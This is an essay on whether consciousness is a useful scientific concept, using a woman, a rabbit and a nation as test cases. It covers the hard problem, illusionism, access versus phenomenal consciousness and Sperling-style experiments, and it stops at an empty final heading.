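# Whether consciousness is a meaningful scientific concept: the hard problem, operational definitions, and the cases of rabbits and groups

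## What "consciousness" means and what is in dispute

The sense of "consciousness" that most interests philosophers and neuroscientists is subjective experience, such as the taste of coffee or the ache of a tooth. Psychologists of the late nineteenth century studied it by observing their own minds. Experts who used this method could easily contradict one another, and the behaviourists of the early twentieth century dropped the topic and studied only observable behaviour (Sergent and de Vignemont, 2026, *Consciousness*). Research on consciousness resumed in the 1980s and 1990s, and the field now has its own journals and conferences. But *Consciousness science* (Cleeremans, Mudrik and Seth, 2025) reports a sense that the field has reached "an uneasy stasis". It cites a review that found over 200 distinct approaches to explaining consciousness, and a survey of experiments on theories of consciousness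 in which only 15% ended up challenging a theory and only 7% tested more than one.

Part of the difficulty is that English speakers use "conscious" for several different things, and a claim that is obvious in one sense may be absurd in another. Suppose a woman steps off a kerb, sees a lorry coming towards her and jumps back. A rabbit feeding in a field sees a hawk overhead and bolts for its burrow. A nation's radar stations pick up bombers heading for the border; the air force scrambles, the government meets and people go down to the shelters. The woman, the rabbit and the nation all respond to a threat, but whether they are all conscious depends first on which sense of the word is meant.

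### The senses of the word

People most often call a creature conscious when it is awake and responsive, rather than asleep, anaesthetised or in a coma. Rosenthal and Weisberg (2025), in *Concepts and definitions of consciousness*, treat this as a biological matter on which researchers have made important progress. The woman and the rabbit are both conscious in this sense, and a vet could quickly confirm it for the rabbit. This sense fits the nation badly because some of its people are always awake, so it has no state of sleep to contrast with waking.

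The word can also take an object, as when a creature is conscious, or aware, *of* something. The creature may sense the thing or simply think of it as present. The woman is aware of the lorry, and the rabbit is aware of the hawk. The radar operators are aware of the bombers, and a few minutes later the ministers are too. It is harder to settle whether the nation is also aware of the bombers, over and above these people. That depends on whether awareness requires anything more than an organisation storing, sharing and acting on information.

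Self-awareness is more demanding, because a creature must also be aware that it is aware. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consciousness* (2004) points out that many animals and even young children may not qualify if this requires an explicit concept of oneself, whereas a wide range of creatures without language would qualify if a rudimentary form is enough. The woman can think "I nearly died". The rabbit probably can't, though it might register in some simpler way that it is the one in danger. The nation seems to fit the definition fairly well, at least formally, since its government issues statements about it, counts its population and keeps records of its decisions.

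Philosophers and psychologists also apply the word to single mental states. A person can perceive something without perceiving it consciously, as when a word flashes up too briefly for her to notice but still affects what she does next. Hardly anyone made this distinction before the late nineteenth century; Descartes held that people are aware of every thought as they have it. Given the distinction, an animal could be awake without having any conscious states, and Rosenthal and Weisberg suggest that the mental states of lizards and frogs might never be conscious. The rabbit's behaviour shows that it was awake and detected the hawk, but this does not settle whether it saw the hawk consciously. The same question arises for the woman, who may have begun to jump before she consciously saw anything.

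The best-known account of this extra thing comes from the philosopher Thomas Nagel. In *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (1974), he argued that an organism has conscious states exactly when there is "something it is like" to be that organism. He explained in a footnote that the phrase refers to how an experience is for the subject, not what it resembles. Most bats find their way by sonar, a sense that people lack. A zoologist can learn how a bat's brain matches the outgoing shriek to the returning echo and still be unable to conceive what this is like for the bat. Nagel did not doubt that bats have experience. He also denied that any account of what mental states do could fully capture conscious experience, because the same account could be given of a robot that behaved like a person and experienced nothing. He allowed that such a robot might be impossible, but held that one could not discover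 this merely by analysing the concept of experience.

Experience in this sense is now called *phenomenal consciousness*. A state has it if there is something it is like to be in that state. In 1995 the philosopher Ned Block distinguished it from *access consciousness*, the availability of information in a mind for reasoning, controlling action and reporting. The question of phenomenal consciousness is whether the woman felt a jolt of terror, whether the rabbit's dash felt like anything to the rabbit or was purely mechanical, and whether there is something it is like to be the country under attack, beyond the terror that millions of individuals feel. Most people would answer yes for the woman, probably for the rabbit, and certainly not for the country.

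Despite its name, "collective consciousness" is a separate subject from whether a nation is conscious. Émile Durkheim, one of the founders of sociology, wrote in the 1890s of the *conscience collective*, which translates as either "collective conscience" or "collective consciousness". He meant the ideas, beliefs and sentiments that members of a society share and that press on each of them from outside, as law and language do. Durkheim did think that society was something new over and above its members, as water is to hydrogen and oxygen, and some critics accused him of believing in a metaphysical "group mind". But the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Émile Durkheim (1858—1917)* explains that shared beliefs and sentiments exist only through individuals. When the bombers come, the nation's collective consciousness includes a common conviction that the country is worth defending. The woman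 at the kerb shares such beliefs, and the rabbit presumably has none. A good survey could measure how widely people hold them, but not whether the nation feels anything.

### Defining experience by example

Nagel's phrase mostly helps people who already half understand it. In *Phenomenal Consciousness, Defined and Defended as Innocently as I Can Manage* (2016), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel tries to improve on it, and begins by explaining why the usual kinds of definition fail. Defining consciousness by its component ideas, as one can define a rectangle, would beg the question against researchers who reject the proposed components. Defining it by its function, as one can define a heart as the organ that pumps blood, fails because researchers disagree about what consciousness does, or whether it does anything. Synonyms such as "qualia" or "stream of experience" raise the same doubts as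 the original word.

The remaining option is to define phenomenal consciousness by example. Schwitzgebel's positive examples include seeing a page of text, the colours that appear when one presses on closed eyes, an imagined tune, sudden fear after a near-accident, a craving for dessert, and dreams. His negative examples include the growth of fingernails, the absorption of fats in the gut, the knowledge that six times four is twenty-four while one is thinking of something else, and a picture that an experimenter flashes and covers too quickly for anyone to see. Phenomenal consciousness is the most obvious feature that the positive examples have and the negative ones lack. People can learn the word "furniture" in the same way, from positive examples such as tables, chairs and lamps and negative ones such as sinks and vacuum cleaners, and then recognise that a dresser is furniture too.

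The woman's fright goes on the positive list. The rabbit and the nation appear on neither list, which suits Schwitzgebel's purpose. He left out contested cases, such as whether people constantly feel their feet in their shoes or whether a snail feels a finger on its eyestalk, because he wanted a definition that leaves room to wonder about them. Defining "conscious" as "able to report" would exclude the rabbit, and defining it as "sensitive to stimuli" would include it, but either definition would settle the question without telling us anything about rabbits.

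Schwitzgebel was replying to Keith Frankish, who defends *illusionism*, the view that phenomenal consciousness seems to exist but does not, and that the seeming is what needs explaining. Frankish had argued that believers in phenomenal consciousness either give it dubious features, such as being private, ineffable or non-physical, or define it so thinly that little remains but a disposition to make certain judgements. Schwitzgebel does not commit himself to the dubious features. He does assume that people who hear the examples will all pick out the same category, and he notes in a later book, *The Weirdness of the World*, that psychologists could test this. He also assumes that the category is real and not a hodgepodge, which is a larger commitment than his relaxed tone suggests. Frankish welcomed the definition as a neutral description of what theories have to explain, but denied that it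 refutes him, because illusionists can accept it too.

### Materialism, functionalism and three theories

*Materialism* is the view that everything, including minds, is made of matter and depends on how that matter is organised. For a materialist, as Schwitzgebel puts it, there is something it is like to be a person and presumably nothing it is like to be a bowl of chicken soup, because the person's parts are organised in the right way. Dualists believe that non-physical substances or properties also exist. Panpsychists think the basic constituents of the world have some element of consciousness.

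*Functionalism* is the view that a mental state is the kind of state it is because of what it does, whatever it is made of. Fear, for example, might be whatever state responds to signs of danger by causing flight, vigilance and a lasting wariness of the place. Neurons do this in the woman and the rabbit, but something else could do it elsewhere. A materialist can reject functionalism and hold that only living nerve tissue can have mental states. But a functionalist cannot deny that a nation is conscious merely because it is made of people and cables. Schwitzgebel argues from related premises that if materialism is true, the United States is probably conscious.

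Scientific theories of consciousness try to specify the right organisation. According to *global workspace theory*, which the neuroscientist Bernard Baars introduced in the late 1980s, a content is conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised systems that otherwise work automatically. The sight of the lorry would be conscious if it became available to the woman's attention, decision-making and control of action, instead of staying in the visual areas that first registered it.

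In *higher-order theory*, a state is conscious when the system represents itself as being in it. In an example from Sergent and de Vignemont, the visual cortex may register a tilted line, but the person sees it consciously only if higher-level regions represent it again, in a form akin to "I see a tilted line".

Proponents of *integrated information theory* start with features they think every experience has, such as being unified and distinct from all other possible experiences, and work out what a physical system would need in order to have them. They conclude that consciousness is the information that a system's causal structure integrates, with the state of each part depending on all the others. They measure it with a quantity called phi.

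These theories have different implications beyond the human case. Higher-order theory may require more than young infants or animals with simpler nervous systems can do, as Sergent and de Vignemont observe, so there is some doubt about whether rabbits would count as conscious under it. Phi can in principle be calculated for any system of connected parts, including a nation, although the theory also requires every experience to have definite boundaries, which complicates the result. Rosenthal and Weisberg trace much of the disagreement to the different concepts of a conscious state from which each camp begins. Some of the apparent dispute over how to explain consciousness may therefore be about what needs explaining.

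### What science asks of a concept

A term is useful to science if researchers can measure what it refers to, if it helps them predict and explain, and if it groups things that belong together. Temperature easily meets all three criteria. Consciousness is hard to measure because the standard method is to ask people what they experienced. A rabbit cannot answer, and hardly anyone would take a spokesman's answer on behalf of a nation as evidence that the nation has experiences.

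A subtler requirement is that a scientific term group together phenomena that share a nature. In *What if 'consciousness' isn't real?* (2026), the philosopher and consciousness researcher Tim Bayne raises the possibility that the word "consciousness" does not belong to the language of science, because it might group phenomena that have no common nature or separate phenomena that do. If the woman's fear and the rabbit's share an underlying nature, findings from her brain scans should help biologists predict something about the rabbit. If the two are alike only as a nation's mobilisation is like a startle, those findings will not apply to the rabbit.

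*The evolutionary functions of consciousness* (2025) describes wide agreement that the word covers several phenomena, which probably involve different brain systems and serve different functions. This is more awkward for "consciousness" as a loose umbrella term than for phenomenal consciousness alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also leaves open the possibility that the many concepts of consciousness pick out aspects of one underlying thing. Bayne cites the philosopher Kathleen Wilkes, who argued in 1988 that ancient Greek, Mandarin, Croatian and English before the seventeenth century have no synonym for "phenomenal consciousness". Bayne concedes that this settles nothing by itself, since those languages have no synonym for "quark" either, but it weakens the assumption that studying minds properly requires the concept.

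### Three questions

Arguments about consciousness often mix up three questions: whether experience exists, whether science can explain it, and whether the word "consciousness" is useful in research. Answering one does not settle the others.

Illusionists deny that phenomenal consciousness exists. They accept that the woman jumped, that her heart raced and that she sincerely says she was terrified. But they deny that there was also something it was like for her to be terrified, and they expect ordinary science to explain why she is so sure there was.

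Someone may be certain that she felt terror and still doubt that any description of her neurons could show why it felt like anything. Her doubt concerns what the philosopher David Chalmers named the *hard problem*, the question of why experience accompanies physical and functional processes at all. Nagel thought that no existing method of reduction could explain experience, though he allowed that a future one might. Rosenthal and Weisberg reply that theorists often rule out an explanation in advance by defining consciousness as something that no other terms can capture. Schwitzgebel's definition doesn't rule one out, because it leaves open whether experience is a brain process.

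Whether the word "consciousness" is useful to science is a separate question from whether consciousness exists. Weeds exist, but no botanist expects a discovery about one weed to hold for the rest. "Consciousness" could be a similar category even if every person and every rabbit has experiences. The term *eliminativism* obscures this distinction because philosophers use it both for the claim that consciousness does not exist and for the proposal that serious science should stop using the word. A biologist may be able to study how rabbits detect hawks without calling them conscious, even if the rabbits feel terror.

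## The hard problem and whether science can reach experience

Much of the present argument over whether science can explain experience goes back to *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness* (Chalmers, 1995), which separated the "easy problems" of consciousness from the hard one. The easy problems include explaining how a brain tells stimuli apart, integrates information, focuses attention, controls behaviour and reports its own states. They are easy only by comparison, since Chalmers expected the details to take a century or two. The hard problem is why any of this comes with experience. A complete account of the woman at the kerb would follow the image of the lorry from her retina to her leg muscles and to the words "I was terrified", but one could still ask why she felt anything.

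### The argument

Chalmers's reasoning comes down to three premises and a conclusion.

1. Cognitive science and neuroscience explain things by describing their structure or by finding mechanisms that perform their functions. (A function here is any causal role in producing behaviour.)
2. The easy problems are all about functions, so these methods suit them.
3. There is more to experience than the functions that go with it. Someone who knew how the brain performs every one of them could still sensibly ask why experience accompanies them.
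4. Therefore an explanation of every function would leave experience unexplained.

Genes can be explained in purely functional terms because to be a gene is, roughly, to store and pass on hereditary information. Once biologists had shown how DNA does this, anyone who complained that they hadn't explained why DNA was a *gene* would have misunderstood the word. Chalmers thinks someone could make the same complaint about experience without making that mistake. Global workspace theory, for example, may explain how information becomes available throughout the brain, but one can still ask why this availability should feel like something. He thinks the same question would arise for explanations based on brain rhythms, chaotic dynamics or quantum effects.

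As Chalmers himself points out, the first premise needs qualifying, because scientists do not explain everything by finding a mechanism. Physicists treat mass and space-time as basic and look for the laws that govern them. In the nineteenth century, Maxwell and others began to treat electric charge as basic too, because mechanical explanations of electromagnetism had failed. Chalmers proposes to treat experience as another basic feature of the world, connected to physical processes by further laws. He therefore concludes only that science cannot explain experience in terms of something simpler, and he calls it premature to say that experience lies outside science altogether.

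Patricia Churchland, a philosopher who works closely with neuroscience, objected to the distinction between easy and hard problems in *The Hornswoggle Problem* (1996). People who are awake can miss a stimulus until they attend to it, so attention may be part of consciousness. Churchland complained that Chalmers ruled this out by definition, when experiments should settle it. Chalmers replied in *Moving Forward on the Problem of Consciousness* that attention and memory each have a functional side and an experiential side, and that only the functional side is easy. This reply protects the second premise but makes it true more or less by definition, so the whole argument then depends on the third premise.

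Churchland also thought that Chalmers was arguing from ignorance. Nobody knew how the brain controls movement or attention either, and people are bad at guessing which problems will prove hard. Astronomers once took an oddity in Mercury's orbit for a minor nuisance, but explaining it took Einstein's physics. Finding out what stars are made of looked hopeless because nobody could fetch a sample, until scientists discovered that each element gives off its own recognisable pattern of light when heated. Chalmers answered that he had not argued from what anyone can or cannot imagine. His claim was that the question about experience is not a question about functions, however much neuroscientists learn. Churchland's examples don't refute this, since they all concern structure or function. They are still a reason for caution, because people who judge that no future account of the brain could answer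 the question know rather little about the brain.

### Zombies

Philosophers often illustrate the third premise with an imaginary creature called a zombie. *Consciousness, Quantum Mechanics, and the Limits of Scientific Objectivism* (DeBrota and List, 2026) describes a zombie as objectively indistinguishable from a person but without any experience. The woman's zombie twin would jump back from the lorry. Her heart would race, a scanner would show the same activity in her brain, and she would tell her friends how frightened she had been, all without having felt any fear.

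The zombie thought experiment extends the argument from what can be explained to what the world contains. If zombies are conceivable, we cannot deduce from the physical facts alone that anyone has experiences. If they are also *possible*, the physical facts do not determine the facts about experience, and materialism is false. Chalmers illustrates this by saying that after creating everything physical, God would have had to do more work to add consciousness.

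Critics attack both steps. Churchland, following Francis Crick, compares the zombie to a gas that stays cold although its molecules are moving fast, and argues that we learn nothing about heat from someone's claim to imagine such a gas. Chalmers would answer that the motion of the molecules already guarantees everything heat does, such as expanding metals and starting fires, so the cold gas seems conceivable only to someone who hasn't fully understood the physics. He would add that the physics leaves out only the feeling of warmth, which is an experience. Other critics accept that zombies are conceivable but deny that they are possible.

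### The comparison with life

Daniel Dennett thought the third premise was a mistake that people could also have made about life. Vitalists held that living things need a vital spirit beyond physics and chemistry. In *Facing Backwards on the Problem of Consciousness*, Dennett (1996) invents a vitalist who expects biologists to explain reproduction, growth, metabolism and self-repair, but insists that they will still have left out life itself. This vitalist claims he can imagine a thing that does all of this without being alive, and Dennett replies that he can't. Churchland recalls a biology teacher at her school who could not see how living things could come from dead molecules and took this as proof that they didn't.

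Chalmers replies that Dennett had to invent his vitalist because the historical ones had a different worry. They doubted that physical mechanisms could do what living things do, and the doubt went away when biochemists showed how the mechanisms work. Nobody was left asking why reproduction and metabolism were accompanied by life. Vitalists had also introduced the vital spirit to explain other things, so biologists could drop it once they had a better explanation. But Chalmers says experience is itself one of the things that need explaining.

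Dennett does not accept that the two cases differ in this way. He lists what impresses him about his own consciousness: he delights in some things and dreads others, a memory can move him to tears, and he can keep only a few items in mind at once. He argues that these are all functions, and that subtracting them leaves nothing except some people's strange conviction that something remains. Chalmers replies with a borrowed analogy. If one takes away a colour's hue, perhaps nothing recognisable remains, but a colour also has brightness and saturation. Similarly, experience might be more than its functions even if it could not exist without them.

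Chalmers's account of vitalism is more convincing as history, and the analogy doesn't show that the hard problem will dissolve as the problem of life did. But Dennett is right that Chalmers never derives the third premise from anything more basic. Chalmers admits that his arguments assume people have experience in a sense that goes beyond functions, and he defends this as the obvious starting point, which a critic would need strong arguments to overturn. The two philosophers disagree about whether what a person finds on looking inward is a fact to be explained or only a belief to be explained. In *Facing up to the hard question of consciousness* (2018), Dennett still called the hard problem a "chimera" and wanted researchers to ask instead what happens after some content reaches consciousness.

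### A brain process under another concept

Many materialists agree with Chalmers that no description of neurons logically implies a description of terror. They explain this by saying that people can think about one thing in two different ways. People knew water as the stuff in rivers long before chemists identified it as H2O, but it was always the same substance. Brown and Papineau's *Illusionism and A Posteriori Physicalism; No Fact of the Matter* sets out this position, which holds that people have special concepts for their own experiences and apply them just by recognising an experience when they have it. These concepts have no logical connection to the concepts of neuroscience, so nobody can reason from one to the other. The woman's terror and a certain pattern of activity in her brain may still be the same thing. On this view, zombies are conceivable but impossible, as water without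 H2O is.

Chalmers objects that an identity has to be derivable from other facts. A person who knows what "gene" means and is given all the facts about DNA can work out that DNA plays the part of a gene, and the same is true of water and H2O. Nobody can work out in this way that a pattern of neural firing is terror, so the materialist has to add the identity as a bare fact, and elsewhere in science the only such bare facts are fundamental laws. Chalmers therefore thinks that these materialists have adopted a theory much like his own under the name of materialism. The philosopher David Papineau has answered that identities are not the kind of thing one explains. For example, once we know that Samuel Clemens was Mark Twain, it makes no sense to ask why he was.

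Papineau's reply is a reasonable defence of materialism, but it gives a reason to stop asking for an explanation of experience rather than hope of finding one. A materialist who accepts his reply can accept Chalmers's conclusion as a point about what people can derive from physical facts, and deny that it reveals anything non-physical.

### Illusionism

Illusionists agree that phenomenal consciousness does not fit into the physical world and conclude that it does not exist. *Illusionism as a Theory of Consciousness* (Frankish, 2016) compares it to psychokinesis, the supposed power to move things by thought. If a man seemed to bend spoons with his mind, scientists could revise physics, look for a known force that might do it, or work out how the trick is done. Frankish recommends the third approach for consciousness, which replaces the hard problem with the "illusion problem" of explaining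 why experience *seems* to have a feel that no physical thing could have.

Frankish suggests that introspection gives people a partial and distorted view of what their senses are doing. The woman's fear is a very complicated state, with effects on her heart, her attention and her plans. Introspection bundles these details together and represents them as one simple feel. Frankish compares this to an ungainly object, described by the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey, that from exactly the right angle looks like a solid triangle that could not exist in three dimensions.

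One argument for the view begins with the zombie twin, who says with complete conviction that she was terrified. Her brain fully explains why she says this, and the woman's brain explains her own words equally well. If a non-physical feel plays no part in causing the woman's belief in it, the belief is poor evidence for it, just as reports of UFOs are poor evidence for UFOs if all of them can be explained without UFOs. This is a serious difficulty for Chalmers, but not for a materialist who thinks that the feel is a brain process and helps to cause the report. Frankish's second argument applies to both positions. When something resists physical explanation and shows up from only one point of view, the simplest hypothesis is usually that it is an illusion, and nobody can check introspection against an independent view of the same feel.

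Most people first react to illusionists by thinking they deny the obvious. Philosophy Now's *The Illusion of Illusionism* asks how someone could be wrong that a thing exists when she has inescapable evidence for it. A person who sees a mirage is still having an experience, even though there is no water, so an illusion of experience seems to be another experience. Frankish replies by defining "seeming" functionally. It seems to someone that she has a feel of terror when her brain represents her state in a certain way and disposes her to make certain judgements, and neither of these has a feel of its own. In *Not Disillusioned*, a reply to commentators, he adds that accusing illusionists of denying the data begs the question, because the dispute is about whether the feel is real or illusory. In *The Ethical Implications of Illusionism*, Frankish (2024) also says that illusionists don't deny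 consciousness itself, only the properties that philosophers have thought make mental states conscious.

This answer is consistent, and saying "I just know it" does little to rebut it. But illusionists have so far mostly promised an explanation rather than given one. Frankish's 2016 article makes a case for a research programme and leaves open how the brain produces such a stubborn illusion. Someone who is more certain of her own terror than of any theory of introspection has no strong reason yet to give up that certainty.

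Brown and Papineau think that illusionists and other materialists do not disagree about the facts. Physicists stopped believing in a fluid called "caloric" when they learned that no fluid flows from hot bodies to cold ones, but astronomers went on believing in stars after learning that stars are not fixed in celestial spheres. The earlier use of the words did not dictate either choice. Brown and Papineau argue that, in the same way, if everything turns out to be physical, people may either drop the word "conscious" or keep it and change some of their beliefs about what it refers to. If they are right, no discovery about the brain will settle the dispute between illusionists and other materialists. Their argument does not apply to Chalmers's disagreement with both camps, which is about what exists.

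### How philosophers divide

*The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, by Bourget and Chalmers, covered 1,785 English-speaking philosophers. According to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 62.42% of the 998 who answered the question accepted or leaned towards the view that there is a hard problem of consciousness, 29.76% said no, and 8.02% gave another answer. Of the 1,610 who answered the question about zombies, 16.40% thought them inconceivable, 36.52% conceivable but not possible, and 24.41% possible.

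On the mind in general, 51.93% of respondents favoured physicalism (here much the same as materialism) and 32.08% opposed it. Given these figures and the previous ones, a good many philosophers presumably believe in both the hard problem and materialism. Only 4.51% favoured eliminativism about consciousness, the option closest to illusionism. The survey is a guide to professional opinion, and one of its two organisers coined the phrase "hard problem". A "yes" on the hard problem also doesn't show whether a philosopher thinks science can find out who or what is conscious.

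### Love's category error

In *Consciousness, AI, and the Limits of Scientific Explanation* (2026), the cognitive scientist Bradley Love argues that a science of phenomenal consciousness is a category error. On Love's account, science is third-personal by nature, meaning that any observer, even an alien, could in principle reproduce its findings. Phenomenal consciousness is first-personal by nature, because it consists in how things are for the one who has it. Love holds that there is no way, even in principle, to get from third-personal findings to first-personal experience, so better instruments will not help. Love rejects Chalmers's proposed laws on the same grounds, asking from whose perspective anyone could state or test them.

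To help people notice the error, Love offers the "Meaning of Life test", which replaces "consciousness" with "the Meaning of Life" in a claim about consciousness. If the result is absurd, the original may be too. Love applies the test to the title of a 2008 article on integrated information theory by Giulio Tononi, the neuroscientist who devised it. The title becomes "The Meaning of Life as Integrated Information", which Love thinks would make a very tedious self-help book.

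Love thinks neuroscientists can study which brain activity goes with reported experiences, how people and animals behave, and how experience breaks down under anaesthesia. Pollsters can similarly find out when people say their lives are meaningful without finding out what the meaning of life is. But in Love's view, scientists cannot settle whether a given animal or machine has experiences. When the biologist Richard Dawkins announced in May 2026 that the chatbot Claude was conscious, and critics ridiculed him, Love thought both sides had made the same mistake.

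The test is weaker than it looks. "Anaesthetists make their patients lose consciousness" is true and "anaesthetists make their patients lose the Meaning of Life" is absurd, but this shows only that the two phrases mean different things. The comparison also assumes that consciousness and the meaning of life are alike in the relevant way, which there is some reason to doubt. In the PhilPapers survey, philosophers split almost evenly between a subjective and an objective meaning of life, and 16.12% thought there was none. Asked whether some adult humans are conscious, 95.15% said yes and 0.18% said no. People can disagree about how to detect something while agreeing that it is there in the clearest cases.

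The main argument has a similar gap. Love is right that scientific evidence has to be open to everyone, but it doesn't follow that the subject of an inquiry has to be. Astronomers cannot collect a sample from a star, so they infer what it contains from its light. If science could study only what everyone can observe directly, it would have to give up much more than consciousness. Love might answer that chemists can heat the same elements in a laboratory and check which light belongs to which, whereas nobody can inspect another person's experience and check it against her brain. This difference makes the inference to experience less secure than the inference to a star's contents, but doesn't rule it out. It also raises a problem of circularity for anyone who wants to build a consciousness meter.

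Love makes such inferences himself. Some critics objected that, on his view, nobody could say that a pocket calculator isn't conscious. Love replies that we can be confident it isn't, because it fails every relevant analogy with ourselves, and that the lack of a scientific measure does not make this conclusion unreliable. But any observer can check how a calculator behaves and how it works, and this is how Love himself described scientific evidence. If such evidence bears on whether a thing has experiences, science can help answer that question. If it does not, Love has no basis for his confidence about the calculator.

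Love also relies on Nagel's bat, but Nagel's puzzle was what a bat's experience is like, not whether it has any. The most important question about the rabbit in the field is whether it has experiences, and Love's argument gives much less reason to think we can't answer that.

DeBrota and List start from the same contrast between first-personal experience and third-personal science but draw a different lesson. They suggest that reality may include first-personal facts, such as the fact that I am seeing a beige computer screen, in addition to the impersonal fact that Christian List is seeing one. Scientists would then have to give up part of the assumption that there is a single objective world, the same from every standpoint. DeBrota and List admit that this is very unorthodox. But if it is even an option, science may not have to be impersonal, even though it has been so far.

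### Explaining and measuring

The hard problem supports the claim that science cannot explain experience, but not the claim that science cannot measure it. By Chalmers's account, physicists don't explain mass in terms of anything simpler, yet anyone with a pair of scales can weigh a bag of flour. Similarly, biologists might gather good evidence that a rabbit's fear feels like something without being able to explain why it does.

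Although no instrument could tell a zombie from a person, the zombie thought experiment requires only that zombies be possible, not that any exist. Chalmers believes that in the actual world, laws of nature tie experience to physical processes. If he is right, a certain physical process would be a reliable sign of experience, and the difficulty would be finding out which one. He thinks people can start from their own experience and other people's reports, but concedes that no public test could be conclusive, so researchers would also have to compare theories for simplicity, coherence and fit with common sense. Showing that experience cannot be measured at all would require the further premise that nothing observable is evidence of it, and neither the hard problem nor the privacy of experience establishes that.

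A well-known bet illustrates the same distinction. In a bar in Bremen in 1998, the neuroscientist Christof Koch bet Chalmers a case of wine that within 25 years someone would discover a specific signature of consciousness in the brain. Both men later forgot the exact terms, which New Scientist (2018) recovered from a journalist's old cassette. The signature was to be a small set of neurons with a short list of intrinsic properties, probably fewer than ten. Koch could have won the bet without addressing the hard problem because, as Chalmers pointed out in the same article, finding a correlate of consciousness is not the same as explaining it.

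Koch lost his bet with Chalmers. Scientific American's *A 25-Year-Old Bet about Consciousness Has Finally Been Settled* describes how the two met on stage at New York University in June 2023, where Koch conceded that the evidence was not "clear", as they had agreed it must be, and handed over the wine. The same evening, researchers presented the first results of a large experiment that compared global workspace theory with integrated information theory by recording volunteers' brain activity as they looked at pictures. Nautilus' *Inside the Big Bet on Consciousness* (2025) explains that some predictions of each theory held and others failed, and that the experiment did not test the core claims of either.

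Chalmers's win in his bet with Koch is hardly evidence for the hard problem, though it is sometimes taken that way. Koch lost because there was still no clear answer about where in the brain experience arises, and Chalmers thinks neuroscientists can make progress on that kind of question. Koch has since bet him that they will have the answer by 2048.

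## Access and report versus subjective experience

Koch and Chalmers bet on where in the brain experience arises, but this is difficult to find out in practice. Researchers usually show people something faint or brief, ask whether they saw it, and compare the brain activity behind "yes" answers with the activity behind "no" answers. The difference should include whatever produces the experience, but also whatever a person needs in order to notice the experience, hold it in mind and press a button. Ned Block has argued since the 1990s that what produces an experience may not be the same as what a person needs to notice and report it.

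### Block's distinction

Block (1995), in *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*, compares "consciousness" to a word that experimenters in seventeenth-century Florence used for both heat and temperature. One of two heat sources seemed hotter when they tested which could melt paraffin, but the other seemed hotter when they measured how much ice each could melt in a given time. Block thinks psychologists similarly confuse phenomenal consciousness with access consciousness. For example, Baars set out to explain experiences such as the feeling of a toothache, but Block considers Baars's global workspace theory a theory of access.

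Block defines a state as access-conscious if its content is "poised" for use as a premise in reasoning and for the rational control of action and speech. Meeting all three conditions is sufficient, but Block does not require speech, because he wants to allow that chimpanzees have access-conscious states. A rabbit might have them too, if what it sees guides its behaviour flexibly enough to count as rational. Access depends on what a content does within a system, so the same thought can be accessible at one time and inaccessible at another. Block says the feel of pain differs from access in this respect, because every pain must have it.

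Block uses blindsight to argue that there could be access without experience. Some patients with damage to the visual cortex say they see nothing in part of their visual field, yet guess well whether a line there is vertical or horizontal. They guess only when someone prompts them. Block imagines a "superblindsighter" who has learned to prompt himself. The knowledge that there is an X in his blind field pops into his thoughts, and he can reason from it and act on it. But he says that there is nothing it is like to see this X, unlike an X elsewhere in his visual field. If we take his word for it, his visual state is access-conscious but not phenomenally conscious. Block knows of no such patient and uses the case only to show that the idea makes sense.

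Block also describes possible cases of experience without access. Brain damage might destroy an animal's centres for reasoning and for controlling action but spare whatever gives it experiences. One hemisphere of a person's brain might have experiences of its own but lack the machinery to use or report them. His most everyday example is someone deep in conversation who realises at noon that a pneumatic drill has been roaring outside for some time. Block thinks this person experienced the noise all along but had access to it only from noon.

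The drill example may not show experience without access. If a friend had asked at five to twelve whether there was a noise outside, the person would presumably have said yes at once, so the noise seems to have been poised for report, as Block's definition of access requires. Or perhaps the person heard nothing until noon and then drew on an unconscious trace of the sound. Kobes (1995), in *Access and what it is like*, denied that either the superblindsighter or the drill shows that experience and access can occur separately. He thought the two terms refer to the same thing on some "tendentious but not implausible" readings. Block replies to people who distrust introspection that it is the first word on experience, though not the last. His later case relies much more on experiments.

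### Sperling's letters

People who glimpse a grid of letters have long insisted that they saw more letters than they could name afterwards. Sperling (1960) tested this in *The Information Available in Brief Visual Presentations*. He showed five subjects cards of letters, or of letters and numbers, usually for 50 milliseconds. When he asked for everything on a card of twelve symbols, they got 4.3 right on average. They got about as many right with six or eight symbols, and varying the exposure from 15 to 500 milliseconds made no systematic difference.

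Sperling then asked subjects to report only one row. On a card with three rows of four symbols, a high tone meant the top row, a medium tone the middle row and a low tone the bottom row. The tone sounded just after the card disappeared, so subjects could not know in advance which row to read. They now got about three of the four symbols right, whichever row he picked. Because the row was chosen at random, Sperling inferred that they had about three quarters of the whole card available, on average 9.1 of the twelve symbols. This advantage faded when the tone was delayed. With a one-second delay, subjects got only 38% of the row right, which corresponds to about four and a half symbols on the card.

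In *Consciousness, accessibility, and the mesh between psychology and neuroscience* (2007), Block also relies on later experiments with longer-lasting effects. Landman and colleagues showed people eight rectangles for half a second, then a blank screen, then eight rectangles again. A line pointed to one rectangle, and subjects had to say whether that rectangle's orientation had changed. When the line appeared with the second set, subjects could keep track of about four rectangles. When it appeared with the first set, they could keep track of nearly all eight. In the crucial trials, the line appeared on the blank screen, and subjects could keep track of six or seven, even when it appeared a second and a half after the first set had gone.

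Sligte and colleagues used up to 32 items and gave their subjects a lot of practice. A pointer late in the blank interval, which lasted up to four seconds, still gave them access to about 16 items. A flash of light about a second after the items disappeared, which would disturb an afterimage in the eye, had no effect, so the subjects were not simply reading an afterimage. A patterned image at the same moment cut performance to the level of ordinary working memory.

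Block's *overflow argument* starts from these results and from the subjects' own descriptions of what they see.

1. People who glimpse such a display experience the specific shapes of all or nearly all the items.
2. The working memory through which they reason about the items and report them holds about four.
3. So they experience more at that moment than their working memory holds.
4. Therefore whatever produces experience in the brain differs at least partly from whatever gives access to it.

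Plenty of evidence supports the limit of about four. Block mentions an experiment in which rhesus monkeys watched experimenters drop apple slices into two buckets. The monkeys reliably chose four slices over three, but chose at random between three and eight.

The dispute is over whether people experience all the shapes. The cueing results alone cannot establish that they do, because Sperling measured how much information was left for a tone to pick out, and a brain can hold information that nobody experiences. Block therefore also needs the subjects' reports that they see all or almost all of the items, which he accepts unless there is evidence against them. He grants that a subject can access any one item if it is cued in time. He had earlier taken Sperling's experiment to show directly that some experiences are inaccessible, but by 2007 he claimed only that the items cannot all be in working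 memory together.

### Do people see all the letters?

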